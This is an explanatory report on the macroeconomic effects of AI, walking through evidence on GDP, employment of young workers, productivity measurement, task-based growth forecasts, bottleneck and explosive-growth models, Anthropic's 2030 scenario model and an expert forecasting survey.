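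Imports explain most of the difference. GDP adds up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracts imports. If an American company buys a $10,000 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $10,000 and so do imports, leaving GDP unchanged. Furman assumes companies import three-quarters of the extra equipment and construction, so only about a quarter of the 1.3 percent adds to American output directly.

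Rising share prices at AI companies have also made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Furman estimates that the building boom and the rise in share prices have together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The model is roughly symmetrical, so an end to both would lower GDP and raise unemployment by about as much.

None of this shows that AI makes anyone more productive, because the boom reflects the cost of building AI rather than the benefit of using it. A boom in building stadiums would also raise demand for builders and electricians. Furman leaves productivity out of the calculation and describes the signs of gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

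### Jobs

Most businesses have reported that AI has had no effect on their headcount. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 95.7 percent reported no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. The answers were similar for large and small firms.

The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, all at Stanford, reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI (Gizmodo, *AI Is Crushing the Early Career Job Market, Stanford Study Finds*). Exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, contain many tasks that AI can do. The study used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The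 August 2026 revision, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026), put the gap at 19 percent.

The 19 percent figure is the gap in employment growth between young workers in exposed occupations and young workers elsewhere. If employment in both groups started at 100 and grew to 110 in less exposed occupations, it would now be about 89 in exposed ones, 19 percent below 110. The figure doesn't mean that 19 percent of these workers lost their jobs to AI. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. The study finds no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

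The 13 and 19 percent figures also come from different methods. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, points out that the gap was already about 15 percent in July 2025 on the new measure. It has therefore widened by about four percentage points in a year, not six.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms, and when they account for remote work and exposure to rising interest rates. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI. It is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

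Danish data, by contrast, initially showed no significant difference between workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and workers whose employers did not. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard made this comparison by linking surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. *AI Chatbots Have “No Significant Impact” on Hours or Pay* (Rowe, 2025) reports that chatbots saved users only about 3 percent of their time. It also reports that pay rose by 3 to 7 percent, but the study found that workers received 3 to 7 percent of the value of the time they saved, which would raise pay by about 0.2 percent at most.

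Newer Danish data do link AI adoption to lower employment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a paper from Denmark's central bank, compares monthly employment at each firm that first used AI in 2023 with that firm's earlier trend. Relative to firms without AI, adopters were 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025. The gap came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and from less hiring rather than layoffs. Employment at adopters was about 25 percent below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7 percent below in other occupations.

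Timing may explain much of the difference from Humlum and Vestergaard, whose data ended in 2024. The gap that Bonin and colleagues found was still small then and has widened steadily since, but they don't claim that AI caused it. A small firm that expects a hard year may cut hiring and try AI as part of the same plan. About half of the adopters also said AI had not yet been profitable.

The Danish study also helps interpret industry-level evidence. Goldman Sachs now finds, according to Lichtenberg, that employment growth has been weaker in American industries outside manufacturing where more firms use AI. Denmark shows a similar pattern across industries, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of it to firms that adopted AI. The exposed industries had more shrinking firms, whether or not those firms had adopted AI.

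Two studies from September 2026 make the American results look less alarming. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent American graduates' unemployment that summer, relative to either earlier summers or older graduates. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. This is consistent with the 19 percent gap, because graduates who can't get a job in an exposed occupation may take one in another occupation. They may earn less or waste some of their training, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

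Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, analyzed 154 million employment records from 41 countries. At companies that adopted AI, junior workers' share of the workforce fell, but mainly because the companies employed more senior people. For example, if a firm keeps all 40 of its junior workers and increases its senior staff from 60 to 80, the junior share drops from 40 percent to 33 percent.

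Brookings, a Washington research organisation, reviewed the evidence on jobs and called it inconclusive, and called claims of harm to particular groups premature. The second judgement is fair if those claims mean that AI has been shown to cause the harm. But American payrolls and Danish firm records, studied with different methods, both show weaker hiring in occupations exposed to AI. AI is plausibly one cause of young people's difficulties in those occupations, but the evidence for a general loss of jobs is very weak.

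### Why real effects may not show up yet

Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David showed that American factories had electrified only a little more than half of their machinery by the early 1920s. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) draws on David's work to explain the delay. Factories had arranged their machines around one large engine that drove them through belts. Replacing that engine with an electric motor saved little. The bigger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not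 pick up until the mid-1990s.

A new technology can make measured productivity fall before it rises. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the "productivity J-curve", and Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, applies it to AI. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a day. If five of them spend a year reorganising the firm around AI, output falls to 95 while working hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The reorganisation is an investment, but the statistics don't include it in output. If output then rises to 110 with the same staff, measured productivity rises by almost 16 percent from its low, although it is only 10 percent above its starting level.

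Furman told Yicai that some firms are in this early phase, most have not yet used AI on any scale, and perhaps 10 percent have achieved significant gains. The average gain across these firms could easily be close to zero. The J-curve is plausible, but it can be used to excuse any disappointing figure. It implies that firms that reorganised early should improve before others, so if they still show no gains after several years, the explanation fails.

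GDP may also leave out some of AI's benefits. It excludes the value of free services, such as a chatbot that explains a medical letter to a patient, and it can fail to capture rapid improvements in quality. Statisticians calculate "real" output by dividing spending by a price index. If a customer spends $100 on AI each year and the price of a given level of ability falls by 90 percent, the customer gets ten times as much AI in the second year. But if the price index doesn't reflect that fall, measured real output will show no growth.

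Economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada tried to correct for this in a paper. They estimate that the US AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of GDP, and was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year, or 27-fold, after adjusting for quality, according to the newsletter Import AI. Spending on AI computing rose far less, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. The rest of the estimated growth comes mainly from more efficient chips and models, which make the same ability much cheaper. Anton Korinek, a co-author, is now affiliated with Anthropic but did most of the research before joining.

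The 2,600 percent figure measures how much AI the sector can supply, and users don't necessarily benefit in proportion. An office that needs one good translation of a contract gains nothing from 26 more. When a business buys AI, the benefit should also appear in what that business sells, but there is little sign of this so far outside technology. The paper gives good reason to doubt that GDP would reveal a rapid change in AI itself, but it isn't evidence of an unmeasured boom in the rest of the economy. Mismeasured prices also can't hide mass unemployment, because payroll counts don't depend on prices.

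### Is AI spreading slowly or quickly?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that factors other than model quality limit how quickly organizations adopt AI, so they expect the delay to continue even as models improve. A hospital that buys a more accurate system still has to retrain its staff, decide who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy its regulators.

Their critics reply that people have taken up AI unusually fast. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using AI by late 2024, a higher share than for personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* cites a 2024 St. Louis Fed estimate that adoption at work was only about as fast as that of computers after IBM launched its PC. Firms are catching up. In Denmark, the share of firms using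 AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, Bonin and colleagues report.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the comparison with computers by arguing that AI may have spread more slowly than the PC did when measured by hours of use. A household that bought a PC in the 1980s spent a large sum and probably meant to use it, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. Counting both the PC buyer and the chatbot user as "adopters" ignores how much each uses the technology.

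The figures on intensity support them for now, since an executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours a week has barely changed how the firm works. But a firm that already pays for an AI service can switch to a better model almost immediately, whereas factory owners had to buy new motors to benefit from better ones. An improved model could therefore raise output quickly in firms that have already reorganised their work around AI. Other firms will mostly fit the new model into their old procedures, as factories did with the first electric motors.

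## Rebuilding an economic forecast from its assumptions

Statistics describe what AI has done up to now, so forecasters have to assume how much work it will be able to take on by 2035, how often firms will use it for that work, and how much they will save. Most published forecasts multiply a few such assumptions, so a reader can redo the calculation with different ones.

### A sum with four inputs

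If baking accounts for 2 percent of a country's spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the country can produce about 0.2 percent more with the same resources. This rule, known as Hulten's theorem, works well for small savings. Acemoglu applies it to AI with four inputs: the share of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years, the average saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the value produced. He includes labour's share because AI saves nothing on the buildings and equipment the work also requires.

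The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* gives his inputs as 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Acemoglu forecasts that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years. The gain is small mainly because AI takes over only 4.6 percent of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23). *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes an earlier version of his paper, which had a gain of 0.71 percent. The calculation also gives 0.71 percent if labour's share is 57 percent. In that earlier version, Acemoglu expected the true figure to be below 0.53 percent, because early trials had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn.

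Someone more optimistic might assume that AI could affect 40 percent of tasks, that firms could profitably automate half of those, and that they would save 40 percent on labour costs. Multiplying these by Acemoglu's labour share gives 4.3 percent, or 4.6 percent with a labour share of 57 percent. None of the new inputs is much more than twice Acemoglu's, but the result is more than six times as large.

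The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8 percent, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with theirs one at a time explains the gap. Raising the share of affected tasks to 60 percent increases the result from 0.66 to 2.0 percent. Raising the share of those tasks that are profitable to automate to 50 percent brings it to 4.3 percent, and raising the saving to 40 percent brings it to 6.4 percent. Labour's share, which they put at 57 percent, accounts for the rest. Economists using the same method can therefore reach estimates of AI's effect that differ tenfold, even when no single input differs by more than a factor of three.

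Cunningham's collection of forecasts allows a similar comparison with other well-known estimates.

| Forecast | Main inputs | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20 percent of tasks affected, 23 percent of those profitable to automate, 27 percent saved | 0.07 percentage points of total factor productivity |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 40 percent of GDP affected, the same 23 percent, savings that rise from 25 to 40 percent over several decades | 0.15 points of productivity and GDP |
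| OECD, 2024 | 30 percent saved, with scenarios that vary how easily resources shift between industries | 0.25 to 0.6 points of total factor productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 60 percent of tasks affected, 50 percent of those profitable to automate, 40 percent saved | 0.68 points of total factor productivity |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Two-thirds of jobs affected to some degree, up to a quarter of current work replaced | About 1.5 points of labour productivity |

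The results in the table measure slightly different things. Output per worker usually rises by more than total factor productivity, because firms buy more equipment when it becomes more useful. Aghion and Bunel multiply the gain in total factor productivity by about 1.5 to get the gain in output per worker, which would turn Acemoglu's 0.66 percent into roughly 1 percent. Goldman Sachs also starts its ten-year period when adoption is widespread, so its forecast could be right about the size of the gain even if little has happened by 2033. Acemoglu (2024) wrote in a newspaper column that neither theory nor data supported the most exuberant forecasts.

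Newer evidence suggests Acemoglu's estimate is too low. Using records of how people use Claude, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI already affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks. They assume that people use it about a tenth of the times those tasks come up, and that it then raises productivity by around 42 percent (0.35 in the logarithms their model uses). With a labour share of 60 percent, the gain so far is about 0.3 percent (0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35). That is too small to find in national statistics, but it is already almost half of what Acemoglu expected in ten years. Because the estimate depends on an assumed gain per task, it only weakly supports any particular higher forecast.

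Adoption is probably the hardest input to predict. The OECD's 2026 estimates for seven high-income economies therefore include slow, medium and fast adoption, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026). The formula also omits benefits that are not savings on existing tasks, such as a drug that nobody could have developed without AI. The Penn Wharton estimate excludes new products and improvements in quality.

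### Why automating many tasks need not bring explosive growth

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when the savings are very large. If AI made much of the economy's work almost free, the work it couldn't do would limit output.

A hypothetical law firm has ten lawyers who handle 100 cases a year. Three do research and seven appear in court. If AI does all the research at no cost, the three researchers can move to court work. The firm can then handle 143 cases (100 × 10/7), assuming each case needs as much time in court as before. Making the AI better at research would not increase that number.

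The firm can do better if more research shortens the time in court. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. An elasticity of zero means every case needs research and court time in fixed proportions. If the elasticity is 0.5 and research becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to court work, the firm will use about 5 percent more research relative to court work.

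Suppose AI makes tasks that account for a share *s* of all spending completely free. If the elasticity σ is below 1, output can rise to at most this multiple of its old level:

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

The formula comes from the cost of producing one unit of output. In the standard model, economists raise each task's cost to the power 1 − σ, add up the results weighted by the tasks' shares of spending, and raise the sum to the power 1/(1 − σ). If every task costs 1 at first, so does a unit of output. When tasks that make up a share s of spending become free, the sum falls to 1 − s and the unit cost falls to (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ)). The same resources then produce more output, in inverse proportion to the unit cost.

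If tasks worth 30 percent of spending become free and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − 0.3)², or 2.04 times its old level. With no substitution, the limit is 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43 times, as in the law firm.

| Share of spending that becomes free | No substitution | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
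| 30 percent | 1.43 times | 2.04 times | 5.9 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |

Each further improvement to the automated tasks raises output by less. With an elasticity of 0.5, cutting the cost of 30 percent of tasks by 90 percent raises output 1.58 times, and cutting it by 99 percent raises output 1.88 times. After the 90 percent cut, the automated tasks account for only 12 percent of spending, because people spend a larger share of their money on work that is still expensive, a shift economists call the Baumol effect.

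The calculation assumes a fixed amount of a single input, such as labour, that can move freely between tasks. Output could exceed the limit if people build more machines, find new kinds of work or improve the tasks that AI can't do. But if the law firm's researchers can't work in court and each case needs research and court work in fixed proportions, the firm can't handle any more cases even when research is free. With an elasticity of 0.5, ruling out movement between tasks lowers the limit from 2.04 to 1.43.

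A forecast can depend heavily on whether displaced workers are assumed to move into other tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. One way to reach that number is to assume that the elasticity is 0.2 and that displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If those workers could move freely into the remaining tasks, output would rise to almost 2.4 times its original level with the same elasticity.

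The elasticity is also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, but they report other estimates both below and above one. At one or above, the formula's limit disappears, because enough of the free tasks can make up for any shortage of the others.

Even if a low elasticity creates a bottleneck that prevents endless acceleration, there can still be a burst of explosive growth if automation happens quickly. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). If output rises to 2.04 times its starting level over 30 years, this adds about 2.4 percent a year to growth. The same rise adds 7.4 percent a year over ten years and 27 percent a year over three.

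Economists who stress bottlenecks usually expect AI's economic effects to arrive slowly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that in a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and any growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But Jones also writes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of the economy's bottlenecks.

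### How growth could become explosive

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* explains that forecasters often reserve the term "explosive growth" for rates of about 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. The case for expecting such growth starts from the fact that people can build machines much faster than they can raise and train workers.

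Today, adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns. If 40 percent of income goes to capital, doubling the machines in a standard model raises output by only about 32 percent (2^0.4 = 1.32), because the same number of people have to run them. If AI and robots could do every task, doubling the machines would double output. The economy could then invest part of that output in more machines, without waiting for the population to grow.

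Even full automation would not guarantee explosive growth. Growth in a fully automated economy equals the share of output that people invest, divided by the ratio of capital to yearly output, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. Korinek and colleagues estimate that the American capital stock is worth about 3.5 times yearly output and that 5 percent of it wears out each year. With those figures, if people invested a quarter of output, growth would be only 2.1 percent (0.25/3.5 − 0.05). If machines were so productive that the economy needed capital worth only one year's output, growth would be 20 percent (0.25/1 − 0.05).

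So AI workers would have to be cheap compared with what they produce. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says each dollar spent on running AI models must ultimately produce more than a dollar of output. It is unclear whether AI can meet this condition. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, calls the computing cost of systems that could replace people highly uncertain. Robots would add to the cost, as would higher chip prices if demand surged.

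Faster research could bring these costs down. New ideas make machines more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. If AI does that research, a shortage of human scientists no longer slows the cycle. In 2026, Tom Davidson and three co-authors modelled an explosive acceleration driven by research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, includes a "singularity", or growth without bound, among the possible outcomes.

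But research has its own bottlenecks. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of a scientist who reads papers and pipettes fluids into test tubes. Even if AI summarises every paper instantly, someone still has to do the pipetting before the next paper can appear.

In a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, tasks differ in how much computing they require, and AI takes over harder tasks as computing power grows. If task difficulty has a limit and AI reaches it within 20 years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year. Wages fall by about 85 percent, because people then earn only what it would cost to use a machine for the same work. If tasks can become harder without limit, AI never takes over all of them, and the economy follows a business-as-usual path. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether some human work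 will always be beyond AI's reach.

In Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model, growth can become very fast before AI automates all tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to automate roughly 50 to 70 percent of them. Cunningham reports that world growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2035 under the model's default settings.

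GATE also implies that a hypothetical planner seeking to make people best off in the long run would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, around thirty times what American companies now spend on data centres in a year. Either investors are missing an extraordinary opportunity or the model overstates the returns on computing. Erdil, its lead author, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent a year over the next ten years.

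### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas show that even a modified textbook model can produce explosive growth. They doubt that growth will exceed 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years because five conditions would all have to hold:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than on personal services, scarce physical resources or anything else that AI can't fully produce.
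3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI would have to automate to produce a given growth rate. After 15 years, output would be about 3.1 times as high with 10 percent annual growth as with 2 percent. For AI to achieve that with an elasticity of 0.5 and no extra capital, tasks that account for 43 percent of spending would have to become free. Growth of 4.5 percent, the middle of the range that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, would require only about 17 percent.

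Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of American workers, and labour receives about 60 percent of income, so cognitive labour accounts for roughly 37 percent of spending (0.62 × 0.60). Even if AI did all of it at no cost within 15 years, the formula would give growth of only about 8.5 percent a year. Investment in new machines could raise that figure, but any cognitive work that people still had to do would reduce it. This result supports Moll and Imas's doubts about double-digit growth, but also shows that growth could be well above 5 percent without robots.

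Two earlier works, Erdil and Besiroglu's and GATE, contain a reply to Moll and Imas. Bottlenecks matter less if automation is fast, and in GATE, growth passes 20 percent while humans still do most tasks. But both arguments depend on rapid automation, the condition that current data support least. People still use AI for only a small share of the tasks it could help with.

Rungcharoenkitkul's *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives some support to Moll and Imas's doubts about buyers. It argues that automation on a huge scale would raise investment's share of output and leave a smaller share for consumers. Companies would then have less reason to pay for new AI, because they would make fewer sales from it. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) makes the broader criticism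 that economists ask how much AI could raise output, but few ask what people would want the extra output for.

A shortage of buyers could be avoided if the owners of capital spent or invested their higher incomes, or if governments taxed some of the gains and passed them on to people who would spend them. These responses would have to be large, however. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, income from capital in 2030 is 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while total labour income is almost the same, so almost all the new purchasing power would belong to the owners of capital.

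The condition about cyberattacks is probably the easiest to meet. An attack that cut output by 5 percent for a year would do terrible damage, but growth would recover as firms repaired their systems. Attacks would keep growth low for a decade only if they became steadily more destructive or made firms unwilling to use AI at all.

A short burst of growth may not require explosive progress in research. In the same extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent even though AI's help with research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. The scenario assumes that AI itself improves very quickly, which might require AI to automate AI research, but that is a narrower condition than explosive progress in every field. Keeping growth above 10 percent for decades would be much harder without broader progress, since each automated task can become free only once.

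### The Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek and colleagues published their model through the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI systems and has an interest in how people judge their effects. Jones, one of the five authors, became a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, while on leave from Stanford. The paper lists its inputs and equations, so critics can test them.

The model covers the United States from 2026 to 2030. It divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, whose work AI can affect, and everyone else. Each scenario combines the inputs of Acemoglu's calculation with assumptions about how disruptive AI is for workers.

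| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it when those tasks come up | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that use in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI automates | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **GDP in 2030, compared with no AI** | **+1.6%** | **+8.3%** | **+32.4%** |
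| GDP growth in the year to the start of 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60 percent without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, people use it on 40 percent of occasions, and the gain is 57 percent, or 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying these by labour's share of 60 percent gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 3.2 percent (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45). The exact calculation gives about 3 percent.

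GDP rises by 8.3 percent, much more than the 3 percent gain in productivity, because firms need computers and other equipment to do the work that people used to do. The capital stock grows by 13.8 percent relative to an economy without AI. Capital receives about 40 percent of income, so this adds roughly 5 percent to output. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is a gain in productivity, so comparing it directly with the 8.3 percent would exaggerate the disagreement. The 3 percent gain is still nearly five times Acemoglu's and arrives in about six years instead of ten.

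The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and Anthropic's survey of 10,980 American adults doesn't supply them, because it measures the public's expectations, which may be wrong. When Korinek and colleagues fed respondents' answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks suited to it.

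In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent in the final year but averages about 10 percent a year, with GDP rising by 40 percent in the three and a half years from mid-2026. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says this scenario would probably require self-improving AI that firms adopt quickly. The model ends in 2030, so it doesn't show whether such growth would last. Moll and Imas point out that even Anthropic's own model produces double-digit growth only in this scenario.

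#### How much depends on the supply of capital

The results depend considerably on how readily investors provide more machines, data centres and other equipment when returns rise. Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of this capital grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting it. They chose a fairly high figure because companies can build data centres within a year or two and raise money for them worldwide.

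| Extra capital for each 1 percent rise in its rental price | GDP in the extreme scenario | Average wage in the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 percent (the main assumption) | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 percent | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% |

All the figures are for 2030 and compare the scenario with an economy without AI. If the supply of capital is limited, AI's owners can charge more for it, and workers receive less of the gain. A shortage of electricity or chips could therefore turn a rise in average wages into a fall, even if AI's abilities were the same.

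Workers can also lose heavily when AI is only moderately useful. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's AI abilities and adoption with the extreme scenario's job disruption and a limited supply of capital. GDP was 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Protecting cognitive workers' income would have taken 84 percent of the economy's gains.

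Another important assumption is how quickly cognitive workers' wages adjust. In the main version of the extreme scenario, their wages are 11.5 percent lower than without AI and their unemployment rate is 17.9 percent. If wages adjust immediately, they fall by 42 percent but unemployment is only 2.6 percent, so looking only at unemployment could miss most of the damage. If wages adjust very slowly, they are 2.8 percent higher for those who keep their jobs, but 24 percent are unemployed.

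#### What the model leaves out

Some omissions make the growth figures too low. The model excludes rapid progress in robotics and any improvement to AI itself from the ideas that AI helps discover. More than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Other assumptions make the scenarios smoother than reality would be. When people lose their jobs in the model, their lower spending does not cause further job losses. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises, catastrophes and new government policies. It assumes that displaced workers who find a job in another occupation immediately earn the same as everyone else there, although in practice they often take a pay cut.

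Anthropic thanked Acemoglu, Moll and other economists for comments on a draft, but did not ask them to endorse the results. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some also questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

Current data can't show which scenario is most accurate, because all three start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and almost all the differences between them appear after 2027.

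## Weighing partly true claims and forecasts that disagree

Someone who predicts that AI will double American growth by 2030 may be right that AI will soon be able to do most office tasks, but wrong about how quickly firms will hand those tasks over. Calling the prediction "half true" doesn't identify which part is wrong. It is more useful to ask how likely AI is to reach that level of ability, and then how much the economy would change if it did. Karger and colleagues asked economists and other groups each question separately, which makes their survey the best single guide to where informed people disagree.

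### What the survey asked and found

Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026 and published it in March. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Answering took eight hours on average.

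Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could match human professionals' cost and reliability.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
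| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Outperforms every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| **Economists' average probability** | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

Economists therefore gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 percent chance. AI experts, who are closest to the technology, were hardly more optimistic, at 62 percent. The public gave it 59 percent and superforecasters 55 percent.

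The respondents then forecast US GDP growth, first based on their overall expectations and then assuming rapid progress. The table shows each group's median.

| | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

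Even if robots can work in any factory by 2030, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent a year two decades later. Karger and colleagues calculate that this would still make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than the economists' overall forecast implies. Economists also expect rapid progress to cut the share of adults who work or look for work from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly 10 million of the lost jobs. They expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth, up from 71 percent. The United States has seen growth, workforce participation and wealth concentration at these levels before, but it has never seen growth of 30 percent a year.

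Economists most often explained their caution by pointing to the slow spread of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that another, somewhat bolder panel of forecasters associates rapid progress with a doubling of growth in advanced economies.

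### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts in 2025 and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters mostly agree on what very capable AI would do to an economy but disagree on whether it will arrive.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance, a measure of how widely forecasts spread. They asked economists to forecast GDP growth in 2030 as a range rather than a single number. About 84 percent of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1 percent came from disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI progress would bring, and only 0.3 percent came from disagreement about how likely rapid progress was.

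The economists' answers help explain why the last figure is so small. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But the median forecast of growth to 2030 was only 0.7 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with moderate progress. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 6.7 to 20 percent, and lowering that of moderate progress to match, therefore raises the overall growth forecast by less than a tenth of a point (0.133 × 0.7 = 0.09). If everyone believed that rapid progress meant 30 percent growth, the same change in probability would raise the forecast by about 3.6 points.

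So the result holds for people who think that even very capable AI would have moderate effects, as most of these economists do. It doesn't settle why the economists disagree with people in the AI industry who expect explosive growth. Cunningham compared a wider range of forecasts, and he could be right about those.

The survey may also have recorded some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. In the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part, expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid, and forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. An economist who chose the same scenario but expected AI to stall in 2031 would forecast ordinary growth. The survey would treat them as agreeing about AI, because its scenarios stop at 2030. This affects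 the 2050 forecasts more than the 2030 ones.

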